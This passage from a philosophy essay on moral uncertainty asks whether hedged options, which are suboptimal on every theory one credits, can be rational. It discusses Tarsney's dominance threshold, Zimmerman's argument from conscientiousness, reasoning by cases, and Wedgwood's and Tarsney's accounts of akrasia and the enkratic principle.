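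In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold from a weaker principle than MEC. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney argues that it is irrational to choose a dominated option.

In his example, you have tickets to a big game but remember agreeing to help your friend Petunia paint her house. You were on strong painkillers at the time and are not sure whether you made a binding promise. If you did, painting is worth +∞ and going to the game −∞. If you did not, painting is worth 5 and the game 20.

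Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the promise binds you. Painting is then certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50 per cent chance of that. The two are equally likely to be worth at least 20, and only painting can be worth +∞, so painting dominates. If the chance falls to 49 per cent, the game becomes slightly more likely than painting to be worth at least 20, and neither option dominates. So when one option is certainly permissible and you know you would prefer the other if it broke no prohibition, you must avoid that other option if it is at least 50 per cent likely to break one.

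The same threshold applies to white lies and to killing innocent people, which is hard to accept. Stochastic dominance alone would not rule out a death sentence that had a 49 per cent chance of being unjust. Tarsney treats the result as a minimum standard of caution that deontologists may want to strengthen. But he recognizes that if they let the seriousness of a violation count alongside its probability, they move towards the kind of expected-value reasoning they wanted to avoid.

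Tarsney's threshold does not directly settle most choices involving hedged options, because these choices often include no option that is certain to be permissible. But the reasoning behind the threshold gives a clear answer when a hedged option H violates an absolute prohibition under every theory and all such violations are equally bad. H is then certain to have the lowest possible choiceworthiness. Any alternative that might be permissible might be better than H and cannot be worse, so it dominates H.

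Susan's split passes the same test. It is more likely to score at least 98 than giving Anne the whole vial, and more likely to score at least 49 than giving Charlotte the whole vial. A person can therefore accept Susan's choice without accepting hedges that are certain to break an absolute prohibition.

### One option or several

MacAskill and colleagues allow an option to be either an act or a plan made up of several acts. A plan can be suboptimal on every theory even if each act in it is best on one of them.

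Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a case called Two Binary Choices. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to support homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence evenly between total utilitarianism (T1) and a commonsense moral theory (T2). The table shows their choiceworthiness figures, with the average added.

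| Plan | T1 | T2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 10 | -10 | 0 |
| Let two die, fund extinction-risk work | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | -9 | -9 | -9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | -10 | 10 | 0 |

MEC selects the second plan, which is one point short of the best on both theories. Treated as a single option, the plan is hedged, and Jenny knows it is suboptimal. But T2 favours letting two die and T1 favours funding extinction-risk work, so each half of the plan is best on one theory. If she takes the decisions separately, she has only two options each time, so neither decision can involve a hedged option.

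Jenny does the same things whether her choices are treated separately or combined. Letting two die lowers her score by 1 point on T1 and raises it by 19 on T2, wherever the money goes, and funding extinction-risk work does the reverse. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that when the issues are separable like this, MEC's recommendations are the same for separate and combined choices, whereas those of the bargaining rule they are testing are not. If "wrong" means suboptimal, Jenny is sure to do exactly one wrong thing, but she does not know which.

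Philosophers disagree about what counts as one of Jenny's options. Kaczmarek and colleagues count any plan that a person can decide on now. Nobody can make all of a lifetime's decisions at once, but Jenny can easily choose among four combinations, so on this view she chooses a hedged option.

Tarsney counts choices by what a person can control independently. He imagines a device with four buttons. One sends a friend a white lie, one steals $1,000 from a corporation for charity, one does both and one does neither. He thinks that you make two choices by pressing one button, and that deontologists should assess each choice separately. On that view, Jenny makes two choices even if she carries them out with a single movement. Susan arguably makes only one, because any part of the vial she gives Anne is no longer available for Charlotte.

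Tarsney admits that his approach has a counterintuitive implication, which he illustrates with two skiers who are each about to set off a deadly avalanche. You may shoot a skier who means to kill, but not one who is unaware of the danger. If each has an independent 40 per cent chance of being innocent, the risk of shooting an innocent person is below a 50 per cent threshold if you shoot only one, but rises to 64 per cent if you shoot both. Tarsney's view permits you to shoot both with one bullet if you could have shot either one alone, but forbids the same shot if your only other option is to shoot neither.

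However we count options, plans that match no theory are very common. Suppose two theories disagree on ten issues, and each is equally likely to prevail on each issue, independently of the others. The resulting plan has a 1 in 1,024 chance of following the first theory throughout and the same chance of following the second, so it matches one or the other about 0.2 per cent of the time. Real decisions are unlikely to be independent, and one theory may usually prevail. But even if the first theory had a 90 per cent chance of prevailing on each issue, with the issues still independent, the plan would follow it throughout only about 35 per cent of the time.

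Hedging over a whole plan therefore seems ordinary. Anyone who takes several moral theories seriously and makes many decisions will probably end up with a plan that isn't the best according to any of them, much as a person with many beliefs can be confident that some are false. Being sure that a plan is suboptimal is thus weak evidence that it is irrational.

The comparison helps Susan less than it helps Jenny. Jenny can defend each of her acts as the best one according to a theory that may be true, but Susan knows that the act she is performing is suboptimal. A plan can also be ordinary without being harmless. If each of the ten disagreements is about an act that one theory requires and the other strictly forbids, an evenly mixed plan has a 99.9 per cent chance of violating the true theory at least once, whichever theory that is.

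## Whether the hedged option is really wrong

Splitting the vial may not be wrong, even if every theory that Susan takes seriously forbids it. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that Jill, the doctor in the drug case, does nothing wrong when she prescribes the safe drug, although she knows it is not the best one. If the same is true of Susan, she does nothing wrong when she follows MEC and splits the vial.

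### The argument from conscientiousness

Zimmerman's topic is *overall moral obligation*, or what a person morally ought to do, taking every moral consideration into account. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), he explains that a morally conscientious person has this kind of obligation in mind when she asks what she ought to do. He treats the objective, subjective and evidence-relative "oughts" as rival accounts of this one obligation. On the *Objective View*, a person ought to choose the option that is in fact best, and on the *Subjective View*, the one she believes is best. On the *Prospective View*, she ought to choose the one with the best prospects given her evidence, which is usually the one with the highest expected value.

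Zimmerman argues for the Prospective View with a version of the drug case in which Jill can also leave John untreated, and his condition will then be permanent. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, reports his figures: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial cure, 0 for permanent illness and -100 for death. The safe drug has an expected value of 40, doing nothing has 0, and each of the other two drugs has -25. The argument then runs as follows:

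1. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would prescribe the safe drug.
2. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is overall morally wrong.
3. If the Objective View were true and Jill knew it, she would believe that prescribing the safe drug was wrong, because she knows that one of the other drugs is better.
4. She would then have to avoid the safe drug to be conscientious, which contradicts the first step.
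5. So the Objective View is false.

The Prospective View avoids the contradiction, because it implies that Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug.

This argument depends on Jill knowing that the safe drug is not the best. An ordinary case of risk would not be enough. A review of Zimmerman's 2014 book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a doctor who can either prescribe penicillin or do nothing. Penicillin would cure her patient, but for all she knows it is poison. The Objective View implies that she ought to prescribe it, but she doesn't know that, so she can withhold the drug without doing anything she believes is wrong.

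### Doing wrong to avoid a worse wrong

Objectivists can agree that Jill should play safe but reject the second step. In *In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation* (2010), Peter Graham argues that a conscientious person cares how serious a wrong is as well as whether she commits one. On Field's summary of his position, someone in a Jackson case morally ought to choose the best option but prudentially ought to choose the safe one, and given what she believes, she would be blameworthy for choosing the best option. A later chapter, *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, defends objectivism in the same way.

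On the figures above, the safe drug falls 10 points short of a complete cure, while the lethal drug falls 150 points short. A doctor who wants to avoid serious wrongs has good reason to accept a certain loss of 10 instead of a 50 per cent chance of losing 150.

Krister Bykvist made a similar argument in *How to Do Wrong Knowingly and Get Away with It* (2011) and developed it with MacAskill and colleagues in *Moral Uncertainty*. They think Zimmerman's second step is easy to confuse with the weaker principle that a conscientious person never deliberately does something she believes is wrong *rather than something she believes is right*. The two principles usually give the same verdict, because someone who believes one act is wrong generally believes some alternative is right, but they give different verdicts in a Jackson case. Jill knows that one of the other drugs is right, but there is no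 particular drug that she believes is right, so prescribing the safe drug does not violate the weaker principle.

The Notre Dame review allows that an objectivist can respond in this way, but notes that it would be odd for Jill to think "I know this is wrong, but . . ." as she hands over the safe drug. Some of this oddness probably comes from the link between wrongdoing and blame. MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone can do wrong without deserving blame. On their view, Susan has a valid excuse for splitting the vial because she has done her best to find out what is right and still cannot tell. They would blame her if she cared only about avoiding wrongdoing and ignored how serious the possible wrongs were.

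In his 2014 book, Zimmerman replied that Graham's objectivism differed from his own view only in terminology. The two agree about which drug Jill should prescribe but disagree about whether "wrong" refers to the standard she should use to decide or to the one she would use if she knew more.

Smith has two further objections to Zimmerman's argument. First, Zimmerman accepts that a conscientious person may do something that she thinks *might* be wrong. If Jill's philosophical evidence makes the Objective View 99.998 per cent likely to be true, she should still prescribe the safe drug, even though doing so is almost certainly wrong. Smith asks why a conscientious person could act with a 99.998 per cent chance of doing wrong but not when she believes outright that her act is wrong.

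Smith's other objection is that Zimmerman's argument also counts against the Prospective View. Harry is a doctor whose patient, Renee, has a tremor. If he leaves it untreated, she might lose the use of a foot. If he gives her either of the two available treatments, she might lose the use of a hand. The worst possible result has a value of -30 without treatment, -110 with one treatment and -160 with the other. Harry has no idea how likely any of these results are, but a reliable colleague tells him that leaving Renee untreated does not maximize expected value.

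Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still leave her untreated, to avoid the risk of a terrible outcome. But then he would be doing something he knows is wrong on the Prospective View. By Zimmerman's own reasoning, we should reject that view and adopt one on which Harry should make the worst possible loss as small as he can. But a doctor could lack the information to apply that rule too, and the same reasoning would then count against it. Smith concludes that the argument is defective, since it would refute any account of obligation that people sometimes lack the information to apply.

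Zimmerman agreed that a conscientious Harry would leave Renee untreated, and he revised his view to allow for this. On the new version, a person's obligations depend only on the evidence she has actually used. The Notre Dame review raises a problem for this version. Suppose you borrow a book, promise to return it, and then forget about it. Whether the owner still has a right to get it back now depends on what you justifiably believe, and you may have no beliefs about the book at all. Bykvist (2018), in *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman’s Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, also objects that the revised view has troubling implications that conflict with all traditional moral theories.

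### One "ought" or several

Zimmerman and the objectivists both assume that Jill's question has only one correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borrowing labels from the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, calls those who think "ought" has a single sense "debaters" and those who think it has several "dividers". Dividers see no conflict in Jill's choice, because they think the "oughts" that favour different drugs answer different questions.

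Zimmerman rejects this with a variant of the case. One drug would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that another would be, and her evidence favours a third. You know all of this, and Jill asks you what she ought to do. If you name a different drug for each sense of "ought", she will reasonably complain that you have not answered her question, because she wants to know which "ought" she should act on.

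But you know which drug is best for John, so you could tell Jill. Once she believed you, her beliefs, her evidence and the facts would all favour the same drug. If nobody knows which drug is best, a divider, who separates these senses of "ought", can tell Jill to act on the subjective or evidence-relative one, because she cannot act on the objective one.

The Notre Dame review gives a reason for also keeping the objective sense. Suppose you ask a well-informed adviser which of two options you should choose, and she knows that one would be disastrous. On the Prospective View, whatever she tells you will be true, because your obligations depend on your evidence and her advice changes that evidence. If she maliciously recommends the disastrous option and you have good reason to trust her, you ought to choose it. Yet people seek advice to find out what they ought to do, and a good adviser can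 tell them only if there is an answer that does not depend on what she says.

### Applying the argument to moral doubt

The argument from conscientiousness seems to apply to Susan as well. It seems that a conscientious doctor in her position would split the vial. If conscientious people never do what they believe is wrong, then she does not believe that splitting it is wrong. Yet she is certain that either T1 or T2 is true, and both theories forbid splitting the vial.

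Whether the Prospective View helps depends on whose values it uses. Zimmerman does not use the agent's own. The Notre Dame review illustrates why with the example of Achilles, who believes martial glory is the highest good. If his own values determined what he ought to do, he might be morally required to drag Hector's body around the walls of Troy.

Zimmerman does not use the true values either, because a person can face a Jackson case when she is uncertain only about values. In the review's example, Jill can relieve a patient's condition without sacrificing anything that matters morally, or she can cure it with one of two other drugs. To make one she must kill a dog, and to make the other she must wipe out the last members of an unremarkable species of lichen. A wise adviser tells her that one of these acts would sacrifice something immensely important, but doesn't say which. A conscientious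 Jill would settle for relieving the condition, even though she knows that one of the cures is better by the true values.

So Zimmerman weights the possible values of an outcome by how likely they are on the person's evidence. If an outcome O might have value V₁, V₂ and so on, the figure that matters is

Σⱼ Pr(O has value Vⱼ) × Vⱼ

Suppose Susan's evidence, like her credences, is evenly balanced. A point of Charlotte's welfare is then equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, so it counts as 0.5. Splitting the vial is worth 49 + 0.5 × 49 = 73.5, while giving all of it to either patient is worth 50. MEC gives the same figures, but Zimmerman would take them to show what Susan is morally obligated to do. According to Smith, most other defenders of the Prospective View do not think obligation depends on uncertainty about values. On their view, Susan is in the same position as someone who knows everything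 relevant, and splitting the vial is wrong.

| View | Jill prescribes the safe drug | Susan splits the vial |
|---|---|---|
| Objective View | Wrong | Wrong |
| Prospective View, using the true values | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Prospective View, using evidence about values | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Several senses of "ought" | Objectively wrong, subjectively right | Objectively wrong, subjectively right |

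(The last row assumes that the subjective "ought" takes account of moral doubt as well as factual doubt.)

Unlike his verdict on Jill, Zimmerman's verdict on Susan implies that T1 and T2 are both false if "wrong" has only one sense. Both theories imply that splitting the vial is wrong, and he says it is not. Yet Susan was certain that one of them was true. MacAskill and colleagues use this to argue that "ought" must have more than one sense. When we conclude that Susan ought to split the vial, we do not think that she should become less confident in T1 and T2. But if "ought" had the same sense in our conclusion as in T1 and T2, our conclusion would contradict both theories.

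Zimmerman can reply that each theory combines a claim about what has value with a claim about how value determines what is wrong. According to Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, Zimmerman holds that all traditional moral theories assume an option is obligatory if and only if it is actually best in terms of what matters morally. Zimmerman rejects that assumption. T1 could then be right that Charlotte's welfare has no value but mistaken in implying that Susan must therefore give everything to Anne. Susan can keep her credences about the value of chimpanzee welfare and give up only the idea that any suboptimal act is wrong.

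This reply suits Susan's case, because T1 and T2 differ only about the value of Charlotte's welfare. It works less well when theories disagree about more than value. Kiesewetter points out that many Kantians do not think acts are right because they promote or realize some independent value. If they think right acts have value at all, they typically think the acts have it because they are right. Someone unsure whether a man's rights forbid her to dangle his legs over a trolley track is not obviously unsure how much an outcome is worth. To apply his formula to her case, Zimmerman would have to assign a value to respect for rights and weigh it. Kiesewetter prefers the view that obligations depend on the reasons available to a person, which avoids that step.

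Even in Susan's case, the reply does not defend the second step of the argument, because that step concerns what a person *believes* is wrong. Suppose Susan is certain that any suboptimal act is wrong, whichever theory is true. She will believe that splitting the vial is wrong even if Zimmerman is right that it isn't. If she would still split it, and if doing so is conscientious, then conscientious people sometimes do what they believe is wrong. Bykvist draws this conclusion and argues that we should give up the second step to get the right verdict on moral uncertainty.

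Zimmerman could respond that Susan's evidence does not justify such certainty that splitting the vial is wrong. But Smith's point about near-certainty applies here too. It would be strange if Susan could conscientiously split the vial with a 0.002 per cent credence in Zimmerman's view but not with none.

The second step might be defensible if it applied only to factual doubt. Conscientious people could then knowingly do wrong when they were unsure about morality, but not when they were unsure about drugs. This seems arbitrary, because Susan accepts a small, certain wrong to avoid risking a much greater one, and Jill could explain her choice the same way. The restriction makes more sense to someone who thinks moral doubt should not affect what Susan does, but that person would not agree that she ought to split the vial.

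So anyone who thinks Susan should split the vial has good reason to reject the argument from conscientiousness, both in her case and in the drug case. The Prospective View may still be true, but it needs a different defence. And if T1 and T2 are theories about what is wrong, then Susan ought to split the vial only in a further sense of "ought", one that takes her moral doubt into account.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest two ways to understand this further "ought". It could be a second level of moral obligation, which applies when a person is unsure what she ought to do at the first level. Or it could be an "ought" of rationality, which concerns what a morally conscientious person would rationally choose given her credences. On either interpretation, Susan can believe without contradiction that splitting the vial is wrong and that she ought to do it. Whether splitting it would be akratic,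 meaning against her own judgement, is a separate question.

Another of their examples shows how hard it is to do without such an "ought". Suppose Susan will spend years thinking about the moral status of animals, and for $5 she can get a letter from her future self explaining what she concluded. It seems obvious that she should buy the letter and act on it. But it would be better to keep the $5 and give the vial to Anne if T1 is true, or to Charlotte if T2 is true. MacAskill and colleagues assume that knowing the moral truth has no value in itself and will not help Susan later, so buying the letter is suboptimal on both theories. Anyone who recognizes only the objective "ought" has to say that Susan ought not to buy it.

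### Reasoning by cases

There also seems to be a short proof that Susan ought not to split the vial:

- If T1 is true, I ought to avoid splitting the vial.
- If T2 is true, I ought to avoid splitting the vial.
- Either T1 or T2 is true.
- So I ought to avoid splitting the vial.

Kolodny and MacFarlane examine a closely related argument in *Ifs and Oughts*. If the ten miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block it, and if the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block that one. Since the miners are in one shaft or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers either ought to block A or ought to block B, even though they ought to block neither.

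Kolodny and MacFarlane reject the idea that "ought" is ambiguous in this argument. They blame the logic of "if" instead. On their account, what people ought to do depends on the available information, and an "if" clause temporarily adds to that information. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A. But this conclusion depends on the supposition, so the rescuers cannot apply it when they don't know where the miners are.

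This means giving up *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "if p, then q" and "p", for some sentences containing "ought". The rule is still safe when the rescuers have learned that the miners are in shaft A, but it fails when they only suppose this, as they do when reasoning by cases.

Kolodny and MacFarlane's example involves factual doubt, but the account also applies to Susan if what she ought to do can depend on her information about morality. If we add T1 to her information, she ought to give the whole vial to Anne, and if we add T2, she ought to give it all to Charlotte. Either way, she ought not to split it. If we add neither, splitting has the highest expected choiceworthiness, so she ought to split it.

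Dividers can explain the mistake without revising logic. If "ought" is objective throughout, the argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but Susan already knew that conclusion. If "ought" is subjective throughout, the first two premises are false, because T1 could be true without her knowing it, and splitting the vial would still be what she subjectively ought to do. The argument seems to help her decide what to do only if "ought" is objective in the premises and subjective in the conclusion.

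Reasoning by cases about what to do is sometimes sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. If a person ought to choose an option supposing that a claim is true, and also supposing that it is false, and she cannot influence whether it is true, then she ought to choose that option. Suppose Susan has only two options, her original split and a more careful one that spills less of the drug and leaves each patient with 49.5 points of welfare instead of 49. The careful split is better on T1, by 49.5 to 49, and on T2, by 99 to 98, so she can safely reason by cases that she ought to choose it.

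The principle does not require her to avoid splitting the vial, because no single alternative is better than splitting it on both theories. This is easy to miss in the short proof, which uses "avoid splitting the vial" for two very different acts.

As Jill's case showed, a person should not always do what she is sure she objectively ought to do. Daniel Muñoz and Jack Spencer defend this point in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* (2021). They rely on *monotonicity*, roughly the principle that if you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever doing it necessarily involves. If the rescuers objectively ought to block shaft A, then they objectively ought to block one of the shafts, and the same follows if they objectively ought to block shaft B. They therefore know they objectively ought to block one of the shafts, but it would be reckless to act on that knowledge by picking a shaft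 at random.

By the same reasoning, Susan knows that she objectively ought to give the whole vial to one of her patients. But she does not know which patient, and guessing would be as reckless as the rescuers picking a shaft at random.

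## Whether choosing it is akratic

*Akrasia* is acting against one's judgement of what one ought to do, as when someone who believes she should go home stays for another drink. Philosophers have traditionally considered it clearly irrational. Susan believes that splitting the vial is wrong and splits it anyway, so she seems akratic.

### The enkratic principle

The rule she seems to break is the *enkratic principle*, which is roughly that rationality requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do. John Broome has given a precise version of it, which Wedgwood (2013), in *Akrasia and Uncertainty*, restates in simpler terms. Rationality requires you to intend an act if, at the same time:

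1. you believe that you ought to do it,
2. you believe that if you intended to do it, you would do it as a result, and
3. you believe that if you did not intend to do it, you would fail to do it as a result.

The last two conditions limit the principle to acts that depend on what you intend.

Susan believes she ought to avoid splitting the vial, since T1 and T2 both forbid it. She believes she would avoid splitting it if she intended to, and that without that intention she would split it, because she follows MEC. So Broome's principle requires her to intend to avoid splitting the vial, but she intends to split it.

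Susan could comply with the principle by changing her intention or by giving up her belief. On Zimmerman's account of obligation, splitting the vial is not wrong, so she could give up the belief. But anyone who thinks Susan can rationally split the vial while believing it is wrong has to revise the principle.

There is still good reason to revise the principle, because Jill breaks it too. She prescribes the safe drug even though she is certain that she objectively ought to avoid it. Wedgwood's counterexample to the principle is a case modelled on hers, with the destruction of the world in place of a patient's death. He thinks you could be certain that you ought not to take the safe option and still rationally not intend to avoid it.

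A good revision should allow for cases like Susan's without excusing real weakness of will, such as Ruth's. Ruth is a doctor with the same two patients and the same vial, but she is certain that T1 is true. She believes she ought to give Anne the whole vial and splits it anyway, because she cannot bear to watch the chimpanzee die.

### Reading "ought" as subjective

One defence of Susan is that the principle concerns the subjective ought. If she accepts MEC, she believes that she subjectively ought to split the vial, and that is what she intends to do. Ruth cannot use this defence because she has no doubts about morality or the facts, so she subjectively ought to do what she believes she objectively ought to do.

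The principle cannot hold for both senses of "ought", because Susan would then have to intend both to split the vial and to avoid splitting it. Wedgwood uses this kind of conflict to argue that the principle is true for only one sense, since it can't be rational to have contradictory intentions.

If that sense is the subjective one, a belief about what is objectively right no longer places any direct demand on a person's intentions. Suppose Ruth has never thought about how people should act on their moral beliefs, and so has no opinion about what she subjectively ought to do. The revised principle does not apply to her, yet she seems just as weak-willed as before.

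The revision also gives too much authority to people's opinions about rationality. Suppose an adviser with an excellent record mistakenly tells Susan that rationality requires her to act on T1 alone. Susan might reasonably believe the adviser, and the revised principle would then require her to give Anne the whole vial. But she still thinks T1 and T2 equally likely, so splitting the vial has the highest expected choiceworthiness. Wedgwood, who makes the point with an oracle, concludes that a rational person is guided by the requirements of rationality themselves, not by her beliefs about them.

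### Considering only fully specified options

Another response starts from the fact that Susan can avoid splitting the vial only by doing something more specific, such as giving all of it to Anne. Wedgwood calls an option *fine-grained* if its description includes everything important about the situation, and *coarse-grained* if it leaves something important out. If the enkratic principle covers only fine-grained options, Susan does not violate it, because there is no fine-grained option she believes she ought to take. Ruth does violate it, because she believes she ought to give Anne the whole vial.

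Traditional descriptions of akrasia are compatible with this restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* quotes Socrates on a person who believes there is "another possible course of action, better than the one he is following". Susan believes there is a better course of action, but she cannot say which it is. Donald Davidson's account is more specific in that his weak-willed agent, as Tenenbaum explains in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, chooses one option while judging another to be better, all things considered. Susan does not make that judgement about giving the whole vial to Anne or giving it to Charlotte.

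However, it is not enough to restrict the principle to fine-grained options. Suppose Susan is 97 per cent confident of T1. In the ordinary sense of "believe", she then believes that she ought to give Anne the whole vial, which is a fully specified option. But the split still has a higher expected choiceworthiness:

0.97 × 49 + 0.03 × 98 = 50.47

Giving everything to Anne scores 50. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) gives a starker example, which Tarsney credits to Wedgwood. You are 99.9 per cent confident that an act will save one life and have no other important effects, but there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it will destroy a city and kill a million people. You believe the act will turn out to be the best, yet doing it would be absurd.

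So the principle must also be restricted to cases in which the person is certain. Wedgwood accepts the principle with both restrictions but points out that it then applies to very few choices. He also argues that the certainty it needs is not always available. In a series of cases that differ only slightly from one to the next, it can be rational to be very confident in the first case that you ought to do something, and very confident in the last that it is not the case that you ought to. Somewhere in between there must be cases in which only middling confidence is rational, even though there is still a fact about whether you ought to do it.

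The more serious problem is that the restricted principle permits too much. Suppose Susan pours the drug down the sink, and both patients die. That scores 0 on T1 and T2, while giving Anne the whole vial scores 50 on both. Susan is certain that she ought not to pour the drug away, but there is no fully specified option that she is certain she ought to take. The restricted principle therefore permits pouring the drug away, just as it permits splitting it.

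### Expected value in place of belief

Wedgwood thinks that if the restricted principle is true, a more general principle must explain why. He proposes that rationality requires people to have intentions that maximize expected choiceworthiness. He defines an option's choiceworthiness as how close it comes to being what the person objectively ought to do. An option can fall short of that standard only slightly or, in his word, "atrociously".

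When the options are fully specified, the expected choiceworthiness of intending an option A is

Σ_W V(W) × P(W | the person intends A)

where each W is a possible way things might be, V(W) is the choiceworthiness of what the person does in W, and P gives the probability of W supposing that she intends A. The possibilities differ about morality as well as about the facts. For Susan there are only two that matter, one in which T1 is true and one in which T2 is true, and the formula gives the same figures as MEC, so she should intend to split the vial.

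The restricted principle is a special case of the new one. If you are rationally certain that an option is the most choiceworthy, it ranks first in every possibility to which you give any credence, so it also has the highest average choiceworthiness. If Ruth's certainty about T1 is justified, she is in this position, and her decision to split the vial is irrational. Pouring the drug away is also irrational under the new principle.

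Wedgwood describes the change as a move from beliefs to expectations. A belief concerns a single claim, such as "I ought to avoid splitting the vial", while an expectation depends on the person's credences in a full range of possibilities. Susan's belief that she ought to avoid splitting the vial is true whichever theory is correct, but it leaves out that the alternatives might be far worse.

The table compares the four versions of the principle, assuming that Susan accepts MEC and that Ruth has good grounds for her certainty and knows that she subjectively ought to act on it.

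| Version of the principle | Susan splits the vial | Susan, 97% sure of T1, splits the vial | Susan pours the drug away | Ruth splits the vial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any belief about what one ought to do | Irrational | Irrational | Irrational | Irrational |
| Beliefs about the subjective ought | Not irrational | Not irrational | Irrational | Irrational |
| Certainty about a fully specified option | Not irrational | Not irrational | Not irrational | Irrational |
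| Expected choiceworthiness | Not irrational | Not irrational | Irrational | Irrational |

Wedgwood's principle gives plausible verdicts in all four columns, but it is essentially MEC. A critic who suspects that MEC leads people into akrasia will not be reassured that Susan's choice satisfies MEC. Wedgwood also argues independently that his principle explains why the restricted one is true, but other rules would explain it equally well. My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible, also tells a person to take an option if she is certain that it is the only permissible one. The case against that rule rests on its verdict in cases like Jill's, so the argument for Wedgwood's principle depends heavily on our judgements about those cases.

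His principle also needs more information than the ones it replaces. Susan can believe that an act is wrong with no idea how wrong it is, but expected choiceworthiness, like MEC, requires comparing how much better or worse acts are, both within and between theories.

Wedgwood's principle faces a further difficulty as an account of akrasia. It uses the credences that it would be rational for a person to have, even if she does not have them. Suppose that Ruth's evidence leaves T1 and T2 equally likely, and she is certain of T1 only because she is dogmatic. Splitting the vial then maximizes expected choiceworthiness, so she has formed the intention that the principle recommends. Wedgwood can still call her irrational, because she should not be certain. But most people would say that her problem is a conflict between what she believes and what she does, whereas on his principle the fault lies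 entirely in her belief.

### Tarsney's enkratic argument for hedging

Wedgwood's principle suggests that hedging is compatible with the idea behind the enkratic principle. Tarsney uses that idea to argue that rationality sometimes requires hedging.

Tarsney contrasts two conceptions of rationality. On the *Humean* conception, a rational person does what she believes will best satisfy her desires. On the *enkratic* conception, she does what her beliefs about the value of her options support, whatever she wants. He supports the enkratic conception with the case of Simon, who believes that fasting in the desert would be best but that a life of drunken revelry would best satisfy his desires. Tarsney thinks fasting fits better with Simon's state of mind as a whole. If Simon fasts, he can justify the choice to himself, but if he chooses revelry, he will have reason to think himself weak-willed.

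The argument from there to hedging has three steps:

1. If a person fully believes, with conclusive justification, that morality objectively requires her to choose an option, she has some subjective reason to choose it. Tarsney calls this *Weak Subjective Rationalism*.
2. If she only partly believes it, with the same kind of justification, she still has some subjective reason to choose the option, and that reason is stronger the higher her credence. He calls this *Strong Subjective Rationalism*.
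3. The strength of such a reason also depends on how much is at stake according to the theory behind it, and people can at least sometimes compare the stakes across theories.

The enkratic conception directly supports the first step, since it implies that someone who believes she ought to do something but feels no motivation to do it is incoherent. Tarsney suggests that the second step might have a similar defence, since it also seems incoherent to think that an option might be best and feel no motivation to choose it. He does not develop this suggestion, relying instead on a comparison with factual doubt. He challenges his opponents to explain why factual doubt should matter and moral doubt should not.

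He illustrates the comparison with a newly elected World Dictator for Life who must choose how society will live. The dictator is evenly divided between a theory based on the value of pleasure and one based on the value of human excellence. The table shows the average benefit per person under each theory.

| Scheme | Excellence theory (T1) | Pleasure theory (T2) |
|---|---|---|
| Spartan: austere lives of work, reading and exercise | 100 | 0 |
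| Eudaemonist: a free society with good education and pleasure-enhancing drugs | 95 | 95 |
| Transhumanist: lives spent inside pleasure machines | 0 | 100 |

The eudaemonist scheme is a hedged option, and Tarsney thinks nearly everyone in the dictator's position would choose it. He asks those who would whether they see their choice as a personal quirk or as a response to reasons. If they see it as a response to reasons, they already accept that moral doubt affects what it is rational to do.

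The answer does not depend on a precise exchange rate between pleasure and excellence. Tarsney assumes only that five points is a small but real difference in a person's welfare on either theory. The eudaemonist scheme would still be the best option under MEC, with equal credence in the two theories, if we multiplied one theory's numbers by any factor up to 19.

He also appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can". The dictator cannot reliably choose the best scheme, because he does not know which theory is true, so rationality cannot require him to choose it. This is a good reply to the view that the dictator should do what is objectively best. It is less effective against the charge of akrasia, because the dictator can easily avoid the eudaemonist scheme and is certain that he objectively ought to.

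Tarsney's own description of akrasia seems to cover the dictator. In a footnote, he writes that akrasia is centrally a matter of doing something "that one is certain one objectively ought not do", or of failing to do something one is certain one ought to do. He also considers a version of the enkratic principle that applies to beliefs short of certainty. It requires a person to do what she believes she ought to do, unless the risks are too great if she is mistaken. The dictator is certain that he ought to avoid the eudaemonist scheme, so the exception does not apply. This version also requires him to avoid the scheme, if avoiding it counts as an option.

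The simplest solution is to apply Tarsney's definition and this version of the principle only to fully specified options. In another footnote, Tarsney suggests that we can understand reasons against an option as reasons for each of its alternatives. The dictator's reasons against the eudaemonist scheme are then just his reasons for the Spartan scheme, which come from T1, and his reasons for the transhumanist one, which come from T2. MEC already counts both, so treating the dictator's certainty that the scheme is wrong as an extra reason against it would count the same considerations twice.

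The enkratic conception supports hedging, but not on its own. It explains why a person's moral beliefs should guide her, but the case for giving weight to theories she only half believes depends mostly on the comparison with factual doubt. Even then, someone could accept both forms of subjective rationalism and still reject hedging, because, as Tarsney points out, both are compatible with My Favourite Option. The dictator's reason to prefer two small shortfalls to a gamble on a very large one comes from the third step.

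### Susan and the weak-willed doctor

A formal principle can miss what is wrong with weakness of will, so it helps to compare how Susan and Ruth come to make the same choice.

Ruth acts on a feeling that goes against her judgement. This fits one reading of Aristotle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Aristotle’s Ethics*, on which akrasia occurs because feeling is sometimes a stronger motive than reason. Susan may have no such feeling. She might even be fonder of Anne and wish she could justify giving her the whole vial. Susan's choice also depends on her credences in a way that Ruth's does not. If Susan became 99 per cent confident of T1, MEC would require her to give everything to Anne, and she would do it. Ruth is already certain of T1, but her certainty does not affect what she does.

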